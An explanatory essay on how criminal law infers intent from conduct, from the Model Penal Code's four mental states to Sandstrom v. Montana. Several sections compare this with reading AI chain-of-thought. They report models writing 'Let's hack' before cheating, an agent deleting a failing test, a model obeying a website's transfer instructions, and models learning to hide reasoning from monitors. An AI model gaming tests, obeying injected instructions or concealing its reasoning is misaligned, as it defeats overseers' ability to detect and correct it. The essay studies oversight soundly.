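# Inferring Mental States from Conduct in Law and Inspecting AI Reasoning Directly

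## What the law means by a mental state, and what can be seen of an AI's

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant did something forbidden and did it in a particular state of mind, called *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Nobody can observe that state, so judges and juries infer it from what the defendant did and said, under rules about which inferences they may draw. Many AI systems, however, write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and researchers can partly examine the underlying computations. People investigating a system's misbehaviour therefore sometimes have evidence of its aims that a court would rarely get about a defendant.

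Creim and Burrow (2025), in *The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)*, trace the legal requirement of a guilty mind to a maxim written down around 1115, in the time of Henry I of England. In its fuller version of 1644, the maxim is that an act does not make a person guilty unless the mind is guilty too. For centuries courts described the guilty mind with loose words such as "malice". In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, adopted a model statute for legislatures to copy that replaced these words with four defined terms. By Creim and Burrow's count, thirty American states now use that approach, and some of them mix it with the older law.

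### Four drivers

Suppose a car travelling at 80 miles an hour through a residential neighbourhood hits a pedestrian. Now suppose the driver's mental state varies while the speed, the street and the injury stay the same.

In the first version, the driver recognises a neighbour he hates and steers at him, wanting to hit him. He acts with purpose, which under the *Model Penal Code*, the institute's model statute, means that causing the injury is his "conscious object". In the second version, the driver is fleeing a robbery. He would prefer an empty road, but he sees a pedestrian, realises that the car will run him over, and keeps going. He acts with knowledge, which for a result means being aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. Both examples come from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), reproduced by the legal publisher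 FindLaw.

Now the driver neither wants nor expects to hit anyone, but he knows that someone might step into the road and drives on at 80 anyway. He is reckless because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Kagan noted that speeding through a crowded area may be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%.

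In the last version, the driver is deep in conversation and the danger never crosses his mind. He is negligent if he should have been aware of it and his failure to notice was a gross departure from reasonable care. Because he had no guilty thought to find, the jury compares him with a reasonable person in his position and asks what that person would have noticed.

Strict liability offences require none of the four states. For other offences, proof of a more culpable state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose is enough where the law requires only knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If a statute names no mental state, the *Model Penal Code* sets recklessness as the minimum. The boundaries between the states are less clear than in the example of the drivers. Under the Code, a person "knows" a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless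 he actually believes that it is false. This is similar to the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts may treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. Some federal courts also use "intentionally" to cover both purpose and knowledge.

Whether someone acted knowingly or recklessly can change a prison sentence by years. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which then carried at most ten years. Three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" would raise the minimum to fifteen, and one of Borden's three was for reckless assault. Kagan and three other justices reasoned that force used "against" a person has to be aimed at someone, as it is with the first two drivers but not the reckless one. Justice Clarence Thomas reached the same result on another ground, so Borden avoided the longer sentence. The example of the driver at 80 miles an hour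 comes from Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion for the four dissenters. In his version the driver paralyses a child, and Kavanaugh found it mystifying that this was not force against her.

### Working back from conduct

All four cars could leave the same tyre marks, so a court needs other evidence to tell the drivers apart. The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, publishes model instructions for trial judges to read to juries. In the *Mental States* chapter, the judge explains that direct proof of a mental state is often impossible because "one cannot read another person's mind". Jurors may instead consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, how he acted, and all other circumstances that bear on what he was thinking.

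Lawyers call this circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which someone must infer another fact. The court's usual example, quoted in a decision on FindLaw, is that if a person walks into a building with a wet raincoat and a wet umbrella, it is reasonable to conclude that it is raining. One trial judge instead used the example of inferring an unseen blizzard from ten feet of fresh snow. The defendant, Ramos, complained on appeal that this example allowed only one conclusion, which evidence of intent seldom does.

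An inference about intent usually starts from the effect of the act. If an ordinary person would have realised that certain consequences would follow, the jury may find that the defendant realised it too and intended them. Jurors have good reason to infer this when a driver accelerates towards a man in plain view, but the Third Circuit's instruction repeats that they "are not required to" do so.

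Motive is what prompts a person to act, and intent is the state of mind in which he does it. The first driver's motive is hatred, while the getaway driver has no motive to hurt anyone but still knows exactly what he is doing. A bad motive alone does not prove guilt and a good one does not disprove it, but jurors may use motive as a clue to intent, and may acquit because they find no motive.

Planning is often better evidence, because it shows the aim before the act. Suppose the driver had spent the previous week learning when his neighbour went for walks. If the preparation was itself a crime or other misdeed, federal judges may admit it to show a plan, knowledge or the absence of a mistake, but never to show that the defendant is the kind of person who commits crimes. The Third Circuit requires the prosecutor to spell out the chain of inferences, none of which may depend on the defendant's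 bad character.

What people do afterwards is more ambiguous. The New York Courts' *Consciousness of Guilt*, part of the state's guide to evidence, covers false alibis, threats to witnesses, hidden or destroyed evidence, and flight. In one of its cases, a man led police on a high-speed chase, crashed, and fled on foot, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that he knew the car was stolen. In another, an arson defendant lied about his efforts to help other people, and the court refused to infer guilt from the lie because an innocent man might have told it to win praise and keep his job. New York courts treat such evidence as weak because innocent people who fear a wrongful conviction also lie and run. A judge must warn the jury of this weakness if the defendant asks, and the jury may not convict on this evidence alone.

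In practice prosecutors combine these clues. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, compares two federal cases about what a business intended. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising site, removed explicit wording from prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and testified, and prosecutors won convictions against three others at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it served them as it served any other customer, which is weak evidence that it wanted their crimes to succeed, even if it knew about them. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security attributes the difference largely to how closely Backpage had tailored its help to the crime.

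A confession is the most direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking, but it is made after the event by someone who may have reasons not to be fully truthful, and jurors weigh it along with everything else the defendant said. The law also limits what jurors may use to infer intent. In *United States v. Waller* (2011), the trial judge told jurors that they could consider statements the defendant "made or omitted". The Third Circuit reversed the conviction because the instruction allowed the jury to infer intent from his silence after police had arrested him and read him his rights.

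### Rules for the public and rules for officials

A ban on running people over guides the general public, while an instruction about how to infer intent guides officials in judging the public's behaviour and deciding what should follow. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, called the first type a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. He took the distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had separated "Let no man steal" from the order to a judge to hang convicted thieves. Real people can learn both sets of rules. To work out which rules belong to which group, Dan-Cohen imagined a world of "acoustic separation", in which each group hears only its own.

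By this test, most of the law of proof consists of decision rules. A driver who is told that jurors may infer intent from an act's natural consequences learns nothing about how to drive. Jurors need the rule because they cannot see what the driver was thinking. This changes, at least in part, when the actor is an AI model that writes down its reasoning.

### Why a model's reasoning can show its intent

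A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train some of these models, called reasoning models, to write at length while working on a task, before answering or taking an action. This text is called the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), some forty researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made the first joint case for reading the chain of thought as a safety measure.

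Part of their argument rests on how the models compute. Nearly all leading systems use a design called the Transformer, which produces each token by running a calculation through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text. Once the model has written a token, that token becomes input, and the whole stack can work on it again. A line of reasoning with more successive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text. For hard enough tasks, the model needs the chain of thought as working memory, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

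That alone would not make the text readable, since a model could in principle use English words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues answer that models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do.

Training also helps explain why a model's plans can appear in its reasoning. Developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader usually scores the result, such as whether the answer is right or the program runs, and ignores the reasoning. It might penalise a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, but not for planning the cheat in its reasoning, so training has little direct effect on whether the plan appears there. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing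 so, and one that gave a website's instructions as its reason for transferring money.

A chain of thought differs from a confession as evidence because the model writes it before acting and, when the task is hard, uses the writing to work out what to do. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another program but sometimes a person, can read it in time to block the action or send it for review.

The argument is much weaker for easy tasks. A model that doesn't need written reasoning may still write some out of habit, but the damaging part may take place in its layers while the text looks harmless, so a clean chain of thought is poor proof of innocence. The text also isn't always faithful, meaning it doesn't always report what actually produced the behaviour. Korbak and colleagues also warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning could be lost if penalising models for what they write teaches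 them to hide it, if models learn that someone is watching, or if newer designs do long reasoning in numbers instead of text.

### Looking underneath the text

Interpretability research studies those numbers directly. As a model runs, each layer produces long lists of values called activations, and researchers try to establish what patterns in them represent and which ones cause the model's behaviour. This method does not depend on what the model writes, which makes it attractive where the written reasoning, or chain of thought, may be incomplete or misleading. However, its results are harder to obtain and to translate into a statement about aims. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged that interpretability might eventually replace or surpass reading a model's reasoning, but did not yet offer similar insight.

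Reading a model's chain of thought and inspecting its internals can each check the other. Korbak and colleagues propose comparing the words that a monitor treats as important with the words that internal methods pick out. A simpler test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may be reaching its answer mostly without the written reasoning.

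### Intent without a claim about consciousness

Words such as "intend" and "know" need a definition before anyone can apply them to software. A functional definition identifies a mental state by what it does. Under this definition, a model has a goal if something in its workings steers its actions towards a result, and it has a belief if something in its workings represents a fact and its actions depend on that representation. The definition leaves open whether the model experiences anything. Criminal law already applies some of its terms to entities other than human beings. In the *Model Penal Code*, "person" includes a corporation where relevant.

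The four grades carry over fairly well to AI. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the one test that the program fails. If its chain of thought contains a plan to delete the test so that the program will pass, that corresponds to purpose. If the agent writes that clearing out a cluttered folder will certainly delete the test, but clears it anyway to tidy up, that corresponds to knowledge. If it writes that the folder might contain tests and clears it without looking, the nearest grade is recklessness. If the reasoning never mentions tests, an investigator who trusts it can consider only negligence, and has to ask what a careful engineer would have checked.

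## Rules for the public and rules for judges: the duress defence

A driver who takes robbers to a bank because one of them is holding a gun to his head acts with knowledge, in the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, but a court may acquit him on the ground of duress. This defence generally requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way out except the crime. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* explains that legal theorists class duress as an excuse. An excuse means that the act was wrong and society does not want others to copy it, but the person should escape punishment, whereas a justification, such as self-defence, means that the act was permissible.

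Lawmakers who adopt such an excuse have to decide how widely to publicize it. If the driver has heard that courts forgive people in his position, he may give in sooner. Dan-Cohen used duress as his first example of a rule that works best if only judges know it.

### From Bentham to the sealed rooms

Bentham separated the ban on stealing from the order to punish thieves, but he thought the order implied the ban. Telling a judge to hang thieves also clearly tells everyone else not to steal, and probably does so more effectively than the ban itself. On that view, a legal system needs only one set of rules. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen went further and treated all laws as directions to officials. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that Kelsen could not explain the difference between a fine and a tax. Both cost money, but only a fine is a response to breaking a rule meant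 to guide people's behaviour.

Dan-Cohen also rejected the opposite simplification, in which the law consists of rules for the public and judges merely apply them. A judge who sends a thief to prison is following a rule about what judges should do with thieves. That rule is separate from the ban on stealing, which the judge obeys simply by not stealing. The two rules may match perfectly, but they do not logically have to, and whether they should is a question of policy.

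In Dan-Cohen's thought experiment, acoustic separation, the public and judges sit in separate soundproof rooms. To classify a real rule, one can ask which room lawmakers would send it to, given their aims. They would send some rules to both. In reality, each audience can overhear messages meant for the other, so a rule intended for judges may also change how the public behaves, which Dan-Cohen called a side effect. The two kinds of rule conflict when this side effect weakens the message to the public.

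Duress had divided criminal lawyers in this way. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen wanted the law to be at its most emphatic "at the moment when temptation to crime is strongest". Supporters of the defence thought it unfair to punish someone for giving way to pressure that the judges themselves might not have withstood. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers can satisfy both sides. The driver hears only that he must not help robbers, so he has every legal reason to resist, while the judge hears that she should not punish a driver who gave way. Without soundproofing, the driver could hear the judge's rule too, and lawmakers would have to give up some deterrence or some fairness.

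### Sending different messages in practice

In practice, lawyers hear much more law than other people do, which Dan-Cohen called partial acoustic separation. He suggested that legal systems take advantage of it through "selective transmission", conveying different rules to the two groups. He alleged no conspiracy, since a practice can have this effect without anyone designing it. He offered the idea as an interpretation that might make sense of puzzling cases, said that evidence could not prove it, and declined to endorse the practice.

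*On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law* (Singer, 1986) replies directly to Dan-Cohen and sets out the methods he had in mind. A legislature may pass a vague statute, so that cautious people avoid anything it might cover, while courts interpret it narrowly. The legislature may also use an ordinary word that courts give a technical meaning. Courts may also require proof of a guilty mind even when the statute doesn't mention one.

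The best-known candidate is the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s version, quoted in Husak (2022), a prosecutor normally need not show that the defendant knew, or even should have known, that his conduct was a crime. The maxim gives people a reason to learn the law and denies them any advantage from staying ignorant. But it can be harsh on someone who had no reasonable chance to learn it. Dan-Cohen listed nine situations in which he thought courts relaxed the maxim, including reliance on an official source, crimes of failing to act, and activities that few people would expect the law to regulate.

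Legal Theory Lexicon's *Conduct Rules and Decision Rules* (2003) describes how a judge could repeat in plain words that ignorance is no excuse, then acquit the defendant because the mental state required for the crime includes knowledge of a legal fact. Few people without legal training would notice the exception. Suppose a landlady takes a former tenant's belongings because she believes that he owes her for damage and that property law lets her keep them. Some courts would find that she did not intend to steal, even if she was wrong about the law.

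Singer reviewed the cases behind the nine exceptions and found support for far fewer than nine. Several cases appeared under more than one heading, and some contradicted the exceptions. In *Lambert v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman with a criminal record who had not registered with the Los Angeles police, because the trial court had not let her show that she was unaware of the duty. But in *Reyes v. United States*, a federal appeals court upheld the punishment of a man who had been convicted of possessing a little marijuana in 1943 and did not register at the border when he took a short trip to Mexico fourteen years later. Congress had created that duty after his conviction. Dan-Cohen had relied on both cases.

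Other scholars agree more with Dan-Cohen about how often courts excuse ignorance of the law. *Excusing Mistakes of Law* rejects the maxim as a description of American law, but accepts that mistakes about law are excused less readily than mistakes about fact. *Accommodating Legal Ignorance* finds that courts often excuse reasonable ignorance if doing so does not seriously interfere with other people's rights. The maxim is therefore stricter than the practice, but this supports selective transmission less than it seems to, because many of the exceptions are in published opinions and the *Model Penal Code* includes defences for unpublished laws and for reliance on official advice.

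Dan-Cohen predicted more specifically that courts would be stricter about duress with people who are likely to have heard of the defence. He pointed to prisoners who escape after another inmate threatens them with death or rape. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), a California court set five conditions for raising such a threat as a defence, including that the escapee report to the authorities immediately. Dan-Cohen attributed this strictness to the close attention prisoners pay to legal rulings.

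Singer's simpler explanation was that threats inside a prison are hard to prove or disprove, and courts were afraid that escapees would invent them. He added that until about fifteen years earlier courts had refused prisoners this defence altogether, so *Lovercamp* was part of a trend towards leniency, and some later courts treated its conditions only as guidelines. Two leading cases also allowed duress as a defence for witnesses who had lied in court, though a witness is well placed to get legal advice. Singer's explanation fits these cases better than Dan-Cohen's.

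### Who would overhear, and what they would do

Singer thought courts should not try to keep excuses from the public, whether or not they actually do. Newspapers report judgments, jurors learn the rules to apply them, and officials have to obey the criminal law in their private lives. Habitual criminals learn from their court appearances which excuses work, and pass this on in prison. The people who still believed in the harsh version of the law would mostly be those least likely to break it.

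Dan-Cohen had anticipated some of this. In his view, defences such as duress "melt away as soon as one relies upon them", because a person who commits a crime expecting to be excused was not really forced to commit it. Singer replied with the example of a criminal law professor who raises a student's grade under threat of death. She knows about duress, but a prosecutor could hardly ever prove that she had relied on it. If courts took the defence away from everyone who knew of it, they would punish her for her education. Singer also pointed out that the argument is circular, because someone who knows that relying on the defence forfeits it cannot have been relying on it. He also doubted that people in immediate danger think much about criminal law.

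Singer's best historical example is *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked English sailors had killed a companion in their lifeboat for food. The judges ruled that necessity was no defence to murder, and Singer compares their wording to a harsh conduct rule. English judges customarily wore black caps when passing a death sentence, but these judges did not. Newspapers had already predicted clemency, and the Crown granted it. Judges who must announce a rule they think too severe have a motive to let people know that nobody will enforce it. The ruling also failed as a warning to other sailors. The historian Brian Simpson, whose research Singer cites, found that most people afterwards thought the two men's offence had been failing to draw lots.

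There is also a moral objection. People who refrain from something that no court would punish lose some of their freedom to a false threat. Victims may feel cheated when the promised punishment does not come. And if officials apply the excuse only after a conviction, say by reducing the sentence, a person they consider blameless still has a criminal record. Singer concluded that a government that hides the real standard of judgment from its citizens has abandoned the rule of law, even if the hidden standard is more lenient.

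### Holmes's bad man

The importance of hiding the judges' rules from the public depends on why people obey the law. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him. Hart contrasted him with a "puzzled man", who wants to know what the law requires and treats a criminal ban as a reason to refrain even if nobody will enforce it. Plaxton (2012) applies this contrast to acoustic separation in *The Challenge of the Bad Man*. Suppose prosecutors never bring charges for thefts under five dollars. The bad man who learns this no longer has a reason to pay for a chocolate bar. The puzzled man might be misled too, if he took the policy to mean that small thefts were not really wrong.

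Plaxton argues that the only reason to conceal such a policy is to win obedience from people who would otherwise commit offences that go unpunished, so the government is manipulating them instead of persuading them. Dan-Cohen had conceded much of this and called the law's concealment a sign of its underlying brutality. Besides his point about reliance, he argued in mitigation that deterring someone from an act that courts would excuse is less serious than punishing him for an act he did not know was criminal. He also argued that the rule of law matters chiefly because it lets people know how to behave, and that someone who hears only the conduct rules has clear guidance. Plaxton accepts that these points reduce the wrong, but the bad man has still obeyed because officials misled him.

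Courts have disagreed about how much people who reason like the bad man are entitled to know. In *R v Power* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada suggested that prosecutors should not publish the factors they weigh before bringing charges. In 2009 Britain's House of Lords ordered the chief prosecutor for England and Wales to publish his policy on assisted suicide, after a woman named Purdy asked whether her husband would be prosecuted for helping her die abroad. Plaxton warns against reading much into the British ruling, which concerned a single offence and an unusually painful choice.

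Lawmakers can also protect deterrence without keeping any rules secret. Richard Bierschbach and Alex Stein proposed that rules of evidence can offset the effects of rules about liability, a theory discussed in Buell's *Purposes and Effects in Criminal Law* (2007). For example, most American jurisdictions require defendants to prove excuses such as duress, so a driver who hopes to be excused must also expect to convince a jury that the threat was real. The drawback is that honest defendants who cannot prove they were threatened may be convicted.

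Kyron Huigens, a criminal law scholar, questioned whether the excuse conflicts with the ban. He published *Duress Is Not a Justification* in 2004, and later wrote a comment titled "Duress Is Never a Conduct Rule" on Dan-Cohen's argument in the collection *Criminal Law Conversations* (Robinson, Garvey and Ferzan 2011). If duress only excuses, announcing it gives nobody permission to commit a crime, and the puzzled man who hears of it still knows that he should resist the robbers. The problem remains, though, because the bad man wants to know whether he will go to prison and has no interest in permission.

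### Whether mens rea guides people or judges them

Fraud raises a different difficulty, because legislators cannot describe in advance every scheme people may invent. *Novel Criminal Fraud* (Buell, 2006) explains that courts often decide whether a new business practice was fraudulent by asking afterwards whether the defendant was conscious of doing wrong. A trader who hides a transaction because he believes it is dishonest has some warning that it may be illegal, even if no statute mentions it. Buell titled his later comment on Dan-Cohen *Decision Rules as Notice* (2009). In fraud cases, a rule for judges protects people from surprise, which is nearly the reverse of the danger in hidden excuses.

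It also makes mens rea hard to classify. Paul Robinson, a criminal law theorist, distinguishes telling people beforehand what they must not do from deciding afterwards whether someone who did it deserves blame. The philosopher Duff draws a similar line in *Rule-Violations and Wrongdoings* between considerations that guide action and those that guide our judgment of the person who acted. Mens rea seems at first to be a matter of judging afterwards. All four drivers in the earlier example should have slowed down, whatever they were thinking, and the difference between knowledge and recklessness matters mainly to the court that sentences them. Negligence is an especially poor guide to behaviour, because a driver who has failed to notice a danger cannot decide to respond to it.

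For other crimes, however, the mental state is part of what the law forbids. Walking into an open shop is lawful, but under some burglary statutes walking in intending to steal is a serious crime. Anyone who wants to obey such a statute has to consider his own purpose. Rules against recklessness also guide conduct, since a driver who realises that somebody may step into the road can slow down.

Dan-Cohen and Singer disagreed over a case of this kind. In *Regina v. Prince* (1875), an English court convicted a man of taking a girl under sixteen from her father, although he had reasonably believed she was older. One of the judges, Lord Bramwell, thought it wrong to take a girl of any age from her father, and Dan-Cohen thought this explained why Prince had a guilty enough mind to be convicted. In *People v. Hernandez* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a reasonable mistake about a girl's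 age as a defence to statutory rape. Dan-Cohen saw this as evidence that ideas about sexual morality had changed, and that the conduct the law was meant to discourage had changed with them. Singer thought the defence was plainly a decision rule, because the ban on sex with anyone under eighteen had not changed.

The most defensible view is that mens rea requirements both guide people's conduct and sort offenders, and that the balance varies with the crime. They guide conduct when intention makes an otherwise lawful act wrong, or when awareness of a risk is a reason to stop. When the act is wrong whatever the person was thinking, they mainly sort offenders.

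### Three expectations if reasoning were visible

Dan-Cohen's argument concerns who hears which rules. Extending it to actors whose reasoning officials can partly read, such as some AI models, leads to three expectations. These are inferences from the debate above that none of the scholars in it proposed.

**Proxies for intent should lose part of their justification if courts and developers can read reasoning directly.** A proxy is something observable that stands in for a mental state, such as an act from which a court presumes intent. The *Lovercamp* condition that an escapee report immediately is partly a proxy, because a prisoner who ran only from a threat has less reason to stay away. If a court could see that he ran in terror, it would not need his prompt return as evidence of his motive, but it might keep the condition because the public wants prisoners back in custody. Similarly,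 a developer might treat every deletion of a test file as cheating. Reading the model's reasoning might show that a deletion was an accident, but the simple rule would still be easy to enforce and understand. This expectation would be wrong if investigators who could read an actor's reasoning still judged its aims more accurately from conduct alone.

**Decision rules could depend on the actor's actual reasons.** Dan-Cohen wanted to deny duress to people who relied on it, and Singer answered that nobody could prove reliance. A court that could read the law professor's thoughts could tell whether she changed the grade out of fear or because she remembered the defence. An investigator could likewise treat two AI agents differently for the same deletion if one meant to pass a test dishonestly and the other was tidying a folder. But Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?*, describes near-universal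 agreement that courts should not punish people for private thoughts that never lead to conduct. He thinks the difficulty of proving thoughts does not adequately explain that ban, so making them easy to prove would not be enough to lift it.

**Actors who know what officials inspect can be expected to adapt.** A bad man who learned that judges could read his reasons would try to have better-looking ones or to hide the real ones. He might not need anyone to tell him the rule. Dan-Cohen observed in a footnote that even people in a sealed room could perhaps guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. Reinforcement learning gives a model many outcomes to learn from, and a model that learns to follow its grader may pick up standards that nobody wrote into its instructions. Korbak and colleagues warned that a model may also learn to hide reasoning that its grader penalises. Investigators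 would then have to infer its aims from its conduct again.

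## Presuming intent from an act: Sandstrom v. Montana

When jurors have only conduct as evidence of intent, a judge can give them a presumption, a rule under which proof of one fact allows or requires them to find another. A common one was that people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do. The Third Circuit's model instruction lets jurors make this inference but states that they don't have to. In 1977 a Montana judge told a homicide jury that the law "presumes" it, and two years later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of that sentence.

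### The killing of Annie Jessen

In November 1976 David Sandstrom, who was 18, confessed to killing Annie Jessen. A justice read out part of the confession during oral argument at the U.S. Supreme Court, according to the transcript, *David Sandstrom v. State of Montana* (1979). In it, Sandstrom said that Jessen had started to move her wheelchair and that he "got scared", took a knife from the counter and stabbed her in the back five times.

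Prosecutors charged Sandstrom with deliberate homicide, which in Montana meant causing a death "purposely or knowingly". The state defined purpose much as the *Model Penal Code* does, but its test for knowledge was looser, because a killer had to be aware only that death was "highly probable", while the Code requires awareness that it is practically certain.

Sandstrom's lawyer, Byron Boggs, admitted in court that his client had killed Jessen and disputed only his mental state. Boggs pointed out that Sandstrom never said in his confession that he wanted to kill her or knew she was dying. Two court-appointed experts, a psychiatrist and a psychologist, had examined him independently, and each concluded, partly from the same confession, that he had not acted purposely or knowingly. The defence attributed this to a personality disorder made worse by alcohol. Boggs had dropped an insanity defence,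 so he argued only that Sandstrom had not intended to kill, not that he was incapable of intending it. Without that intent, Sandstrom would have been guilty of a lesser crime.

The prosecutor asked the judge to tell the jury that the law "presumes" that everyone intends "the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". Boggs objected that this would make the defence disprove intent, and offered to supply federal decisions on the point. The judge answered, "You can give those to the Supreme Court. The objection is overruled." The jury convicted Sandstrom, and the judge sentenced him to 100 years in prison, the maximum.

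### Four ways to understand the sentence

The effect of the judge's instruction depends on what a juror thinks it requires. Since *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Constitution has required prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who has heard both experts might think it about 70% likely that Sandstrom knew he was killing Jessen. Without the presumption, she should acquit, because a 30% chance that he didn't know is a reasonable doubt.

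The juror might read the instruction as a permissive inference. Five stab wounds in the back are good evidence of intent, and she may give them as much weight as she thinks they deserve. But the prosecutor must still prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, so if she is only 70% sure of it, she acquits.

Or she might think that she must find intent unless the defence has produced some evidence against it. Lawyers call this a burden of production. It is a light burden, and once a defendant meets it, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecutor has to prove intent in the usual way. The experts' testimony would have been enough, so she again acquits. The Montana Supreme Court had adopted this interpretation when it upheld the conviction. Boggs told the justices that it did not fit the trial, because if the defence had already produced its evidence, the judge had no reason to mention the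 presumption.

A stronger version of the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion by requiring the defendant to convince the juror that he lacked intent, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. A 30% chance that Sandstrom lacked intent, which was enough for acquittal in the previous case, is now too small, so she convicts him.

Finally, she might treat the presumption as conclusive. Once she finds that the stabbing was voluntary and that death is an ordinary consequence of stabbing, she must find intent and convict, even if the defence's experts have completely persuaded her that there was none.

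### Why the conviction fell

Montana's attorney general, Michael Greely, argued that the sentence allowed an inference or, at most, obliged the defence to produce some evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a defendant's rights depend on how a reasonable juror could have understood the judge's words. The judge had not told Sandstrom's jurors that they could choose whether to apply the presumption, or that it could be rebutted. Montana's courts could decide what the presumption meant in state law, but not how a jury might have understood it. Montana's rule of evidence 301 also undermined Greely's argument, because it required a party to overcome such a presumption "by a preponderance of evidence". The jurors had never seen the rule, but its drafter had understood the presumption as shifting the burden of persuasion, so a reasonable juror could have done the same.

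The justices held that both stricter versions of the presumption were unconstitutional because each could lead to a conviction without proof of intent beyond a reasonable doubt. They did not decide whether a version that only required the defendant to produce some evidence would be constitutional.

The justices relied on two earlier cases to reject the conclusive version of the presumption. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and said he thought they were abandoned. If he did believe that, he was not knowingly stealing. The trial judge ruled that criminal intent "is presumed by his own act", so the jury did not get to decide what Morissette had believed. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a presumption no testimony could rebut would in effect remove intent from the crime.

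*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) involved manufacturers who had exchanged information about prices. As in *Sandstrom*, the trial judge told jurors that the law presumed intent. If the exchanges had raised or stabilised prices, the companies were presumed to have intended this. The Supreme Court accepted that an effect on prices could support an inference about what the companies knew, but held that jurors had to remain free to consider the other evidence and reject the inference.

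The Court cited *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975) against the burden-shifting version of the presumption. Maine defined murder as killing with malice but required defendants to disprove the malice. Judges told jurors to assume it in any intentional and unlawful killing unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion after sudden provocation.

The trial judge had also told the jury that Sandstrom was innocent until proved guilty, and that the state had to prove purpose or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. The justices did not think this cured the error, because a conscientious juror trying to reconcile the instructions could treat the presumption as the way the state proved intent.

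Greely also argued that because the presumption mentioned only what a person "intends", jurors could have ignored it and convicted Sandstrom for acting knowingly. He thought they had probably believed the experts about purpose and convicted him on knowledge instead. But the verdict did not specify purpose or knowledge, and the Court saw no reason why jurors would have tried to decide the harder question of knowledge when the presumption had made purpose easy to find.

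The decision was unanimous, though Justice William Rehnquist doubted whether this jury had noticed the difference lawyers see between "infer" and "presume". His doubt has some force. The judge had separately told the jurors that they could infer purpose and knowledge from acts and circumstances, and Boggs had no constitutional objection to that. The Court reversed because of how jurors might have understood the instruction, without evidence of how they actually understood it. Greely had conceded the risk and had told Montana's prosecutors to stop asking for the instruction.

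In *State v. Sandstrom* (1979), the Montana Supreme Court then considered whether the error had been harmless. Intent had been the main issue at trial, so the court could not rule out that the instruction had contributed to the verdict, and it ordered a new trial.

Lindsay Johnson was tried in Connecticut after he and four other men abducted and raped a woman and he threw her off a bridge. The judge told the jury that everyone is "conclusively presumed" to intend the natural and necessary consequences of his act, and repeated the presumption when he explained attempted murder. When he explained kidnapping, however, he described intent as largely a matter of inference. Connecticut's highest court reversed the convictions for attempted murder and robbery but upheld the one for kidnapping, because the softer wording had corrected the error on that charge.

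When the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the case in *Connecticut v. Johnson* (1983), four justices wrote that a conclusive presumption of intent works like ordering the jury to find intent. The victim had testified that the men promised to leave her near a telephone, which was some evidence that they did not plan to kill her. Jurors who followed the presumption would not have weighed this testimony. A fifth justice voted to leave the Connecticut ruling in place on other grounds, so the four justices' reasoning did not bind later courts. In *Rose v. Clark* (1986), a majority held that wrongly shifting the burden of proof on intent can be a harmless error if the other evidence is strong enough.

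### What a judge may still tell jurors

The Supreme Court had set out the test for a permissible inference two weeks before it decided Sandstrom's case, in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). New York police had stopped a car carrying three men and a sixteen-year-old girl and seen two large handguns in her open handbag. Under a state statute, a gun's presence in a car was evidence that everyone in the car possessed it. The jury convicted all four of possessing the handguns but acquitted them of possessing a machine gun and heroin found in the boot, which suggests it did not apply the presumption automatically.

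The justices upheld the convictions by five votes to four. If jurors are free to reject an inference and the prosecutor has other evidence, the inference need only be more likely than not true on the facts of that case. The inference here met that test because it was unlikely that the girl alone controlled two heavy pistols lying in plain view of the others. A mandatory presumption has to pass a stricter test, because jurors may convict on it without weighing anything else. Judges therefore disregard the other evidence and ask whether the first fact is enough to prove the second beyond a reasonable doubt.

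*Ulster County* is less strict than *Morissette*, in which the Court had also objected to inviting jurors to assume intent from an isolated fact. The Montana Supreme Court (1980) took the less strict view in an attempted homicide case. The trial judge had told jurors that they "may infer" purpose or knowledge, and the state court contrasted this with the instruction in Sandstrom's case, which had left jurors no discretion.

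### The same problem in England

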